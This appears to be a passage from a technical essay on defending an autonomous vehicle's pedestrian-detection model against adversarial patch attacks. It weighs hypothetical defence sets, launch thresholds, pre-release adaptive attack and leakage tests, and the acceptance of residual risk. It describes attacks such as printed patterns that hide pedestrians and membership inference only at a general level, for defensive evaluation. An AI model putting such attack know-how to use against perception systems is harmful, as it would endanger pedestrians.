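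A missed frame does not always cause a crash, and even a longer miss is less likely to cause one on an ordinary road than at a spot an attacker has chosen. If one in 1,000 ordinary misses ends in a collision, compared with one in 10 successful attacks, adversarial training causes 5 collisions a year and prevents 6. This reverses the earlier conclusion, even though the miss rates and the 100 attacks are the same.

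| How much likelier a successful attack is to end in a collision than an ordinary miss | Attacks a year at which adversarial training breaks even |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 8,333 |
| 10 times | 833 |
| 100 times | 83 |
| 1,000 times | 8 |

This ratio matters as much as the attack rate, and closed-loop simulation can at least give a rough value for it. A team that doesn't know whether to expect 50 attacks or 500 might still learn that the ratio is about 5. That would put the break-even point near 1,700, above both figures, which would be enough to make the decision for now.

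Attacks on a fleet also aren't independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone publishes a working pattern and copycats then try it 10,000 times. The expected number of attacks is 100 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 600 a year, still far below the break-even number of 8,300. But the actual number would be 100 in most years and 10,100 in a year with copycats, when adversarial training would prevent about 6,060 successful attacks and cause 5,000 extra misses.

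A quick response reduces the damage from a bad year. If the 10,000 attempts are spread evenly over the year and the company can send out tested new weights within 30 days, about 820 happen before the fix. The team could therefore train and validate an adversarially trained model before launch and keep it in reserve. This doubles some of the validation work, but it avoids that model's extra misses on ordinary roads unless an attack makes them worth accepting. The plan works only if the company notices the attacks.

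The measured rates are uncertain too. A team needs about 78,000 independent pedestrian encounters per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 0.10% to 0.15% at the 5% significance level. It needs somewhat fewer if it runs both models on the same recordings. Frames from one encounter don't count separately. If wheelchair users make up 0.2% of pedestrians, the sample would include only about 160 of them, far too few to detect a similar rise for that group.

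The fall in attack success from 80% to 20% is probably the least reliable figure. Meyers (2025) concludes in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis on safety-critical systems, that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of how a model performs against real attacks. If a better attack succeeded 50% of the time against the adversarially trained model, the training would prevent only 30 of the 100 attacks instead of 60, and the break-even point would double to about 16,700.

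### Four candidate sets

A launch decision is better based on fixed minimums, because the attack rate is unknown while ordinary misses can be measured. Four hypothetical candidates illustrate this. All of them include hardening, blurred faces and plates, and restricted outputs. The run-time checks compare camera with lidar and slow the vehicle when the two disagree. "Light" adversarial training uses patched versions of only a small share of the images, with extra ordinary footage to recover accuracy. Leakage is the share of training images that a membership attack correctly identifies when it has access to the model's weights and wrongly flags 0.1% of other images.

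| Candidate | Pedestrians missed on ordinary roads | Attacks that succeed | Leakage | Delay per frame | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: run-time checks | 0.10% | 45% | 2% | 57 ms | Sensor calibration, review of false alarms |
| B: full adversarial training | 0.15% | 20% | 5% | 45 ms | New attacks and retraining for each release |
| C: checks and light adversarial training | 0.11% | 28% | 2.5% | 57 ms | Both of the above |
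| D: checks, full adversarial training and private training | 0.60% | 15% | 0.3% | 57 ms | Both of the above, plus privacy accounting and tuning |

The 0.60% for D is generous, given how much accuracy private training has lost in published experiments on street scenes.

A plausible weighted score can favour a set of defences that misses many more pedestrians. If the share of pedestrians found counts for 50%, the share of attacks that fail for 30%, and the share of training images that the membership attack doesn't find for 20%, A scores 86.1, B 92.9, C 91.0 and D 95.1. D scores highest, but it would miss 60,000 pedestrians a year, six times as many as A.

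Ordinary accuracy has the largest of the three weights but almost no effect on the score, because the share of pedestrians found falls only from 99.9% to 99.4%. The 50,000 extra misses lower D's score by a quarter of a point, while stopping 30 more of the 100 attacks raises it by 9 points. A team could fix this by changing the scales, but then the choice of scales would decide the result, and few people who read the final score would notice.

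Now suppose the team sets these minimums before training anything:

- The vehicle can get legal approval, which includes a tested defence against every risk in the assessment.
- It misses no more than 0.12% of pedestrians, and no class of road user or distance band does significantly worse than in the current model.
- Perception takes no more than 60 milliseconds per frame.
- Leakage is no more than 3%.
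- The vehicle slows needlessly no more than once an hour.

B exceeds the limits on misses and leakage, and D exceeds the limit on misses. A and C both meet the overall limits, but C resists more attacks. The team should therefore choose C if it also meets the limits for each class and distance and keeps its false alarms within the limit. If C missed three times as many objects as A beyond 40 m, for instance, the team should choose A.

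Braking distance limits how much delay is acceptable. At 35 mph, a vehicle that detects objects up to 35 m away and needs 20 m to stop has about 0.9 seconds to act. At one frame every 83 milliseconds, a tracker that needs four detections uses 0.33 seconds of that. If perception overran and the software had to skip every second frame, the tracker would need 0.67 seconds, leaving about a quarter of a second for planning and brake response. A small overrun can therefore do as much harm as a large loss of detection range.

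Minimums also have faults. A candidate that misses 0.121% of pedestrians fails and one that misses 0.119% passes, although no affordable test can distinguish them. The choice between A and C also depends on the limit, since A would win at 0.10%. The team should therefore treat results close to the limit as undecided and collect more data, rather than round them to suit the schedule. Someone outside the project should also approve the limits before there are any results, because it's easy to justify a looser limit, such as 0.15%, once the results are known.

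Regulators sometimes set a minimum. For example, the US standard for automatic emergency braking, which includes braking for pedestrians, has measurable test conditions. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* describes a proposal, not yet final, to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. The team has to set most other limits in its own safety case.

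If no candidate meets the minimums, the team can delay the launch or restrict where the vehicle drives. A lower top speed gives every layer more time without reducing accuracy. In the stop-sign simulations, a patch that always worked against one detector at 35 mph never worked against it at 25 mph. Limiting the first fleet to slow streets may protect people better than another round of training.

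### Tests before release

Four tests should come after the last change to the model. A result from an earlier version counts as a forecast.

People who didn't build the defences should run adaptive attacks on the complete system, knowing the weights, the design of the run-time checks and the fallback rules. They need enough computing time for a serious attempt. Meyers reports that attackers can often generate adversarial examples quickly enough to have a computational advantage over defenders. The testers should also check their own attack. Its success rate should rise as the patch gets bigger, and a pattern that covers the whole pedestrian should work almost every time. If not, the search is probably stuck, and a low success rate is weak evidence that the model is robust.

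If 28 of 100 attacks succeed, the true success rate could be from about 20% to 38%, so a test of that size can't reliably distinguish candidate C from a version that is a few points worse.

The team should test the complete vehicle software in closed-loop driving at every speed limit on its planned roads, with and without the attack. Ten runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%. Showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

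Most of these runs have to be simulated, so the simulator needs testing as well. *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) would change the new global regulation to make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. For a perception model, the important limitation is how accurately the simulator renders surfaces and light. A few drives on a closed track with real printed patches, at the simulated distances and speeds, would expose a large error.

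**Leakage audit.** The auditors should attack the final weights, using held-out drives. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% takes many images, because with 10,000 held-out images that rate is only ten false positives, and chance alone could move the count by three in either direction. The audit should also cover any service that lets partners query the model.

The last round of testing uses the exact compressed file that the vehicles will load, running on the production computer. Meyers reports that low-precision hardware can improve robustness with little overhead and without reducing accuracy, but the team has to confirm this on its own build. The testers should repeat the accuracy tests by class and distance, rerun a sample of the attacks and scan for backdoors.

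The team should measure delay on a hot computer with every other program running, and look at the slowest frames, because an average of 57 milliseconds can hide one frame in a thousand that takes 200, which at 12 frames a second would be one every 83 seconds. They should then try to install an altered package and an old but correctly signed one, and confirm that the vehicle refuses both. Finally, they should unplug or blind a sensor and check that the fallback brings the vehicle to a safe speed or a stop.

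If any test leads to new weights, the team must repeat the other three. The schedule needs time for at least one repeat, or pressure to launch will make the second round a formality.

### Accepting the residual risk

Every candidate leaves some risk, and C would still let more than a quarter of the test attacks through. An approval authority decides whether a vehicle meets the rules, but the manufacturer is still responsible for the remaining risk. Under R155 the manufacturer signs a declaration about its security processes, and in the United States it certifies its own vehicles.

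The person at the company who accepts the risk should have the authority to stop the launch and shouldn't be the head of the perception team, whose work is under review. Dede and colleagues recommend teams that combine expertise in cars, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the review needs the same mix. Someone with no stake in the launch date should be able to record a disagreement in writing. Pedestrians bear most of the risk but have no say in approving the launch, which is a strong reason to have outsiders check the safety case.

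A useful risk record is specific enough that later evidence could prove it wrong. For candidate C, the company might record that a printed pattern on clothing, designed by someone with the model's weights, hides a pedestrian in about 28% of test runs. It might also record that it assumes fewer than 300 attacks a year, accepts this risk on streets with speed limits up to 30 mph until June 2027, and has a validated replacement model ready. A statement such as "Residual cybersecurity risk is low" is too vague to be proved false, so it can't trigger a review.

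R155 keeps some of this under outside scrutiny. The manufacturer must report its monitoring results at least once a year, including new attacks and whether its protections still work. It must also notify the authority of changes that affect the vehicle's cybersecurity, and the authority can ask for new tests. In the United States, manufacturers report crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA (2026) asked in March to extend that requirement for three years with lighter paperwork. Crash reports won't reveal a failed attack or a patch that a vehicle passed without harm, so the company has to look for these itself, for example by reviewing every disagreement between camera and lidar at the same location.

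Several events should reopen the decision before its expiry date:

- A confirmed attack on the road, or a published pattern that works on the model or a close relative of it.
- Theft of the weights or a signing key.
- An estimated attack rate above the break-even point, recalculated with the latest collision ratio.
- New weights, a new sensor, a different compression tool or a change of supplier for a pretrained component.
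- Higher speeds, new streets or a new country.
- More false alarms than the limit allows, since operators may respond by weakening the checks.
- A change in the rules. UN Regulation 185 may take effect at the end of January 2027, and a UN working group on AI in vehicles plans to submit its reference document in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Reopening the decision may lead the team to add or remove defences. If the team monitors carefully for two years and finds no attacks, it could reasonably drop a defence that reduces accuracy. The model would then detect some pedestrians it had been missing, which would improve safety just as a needed new defence would.
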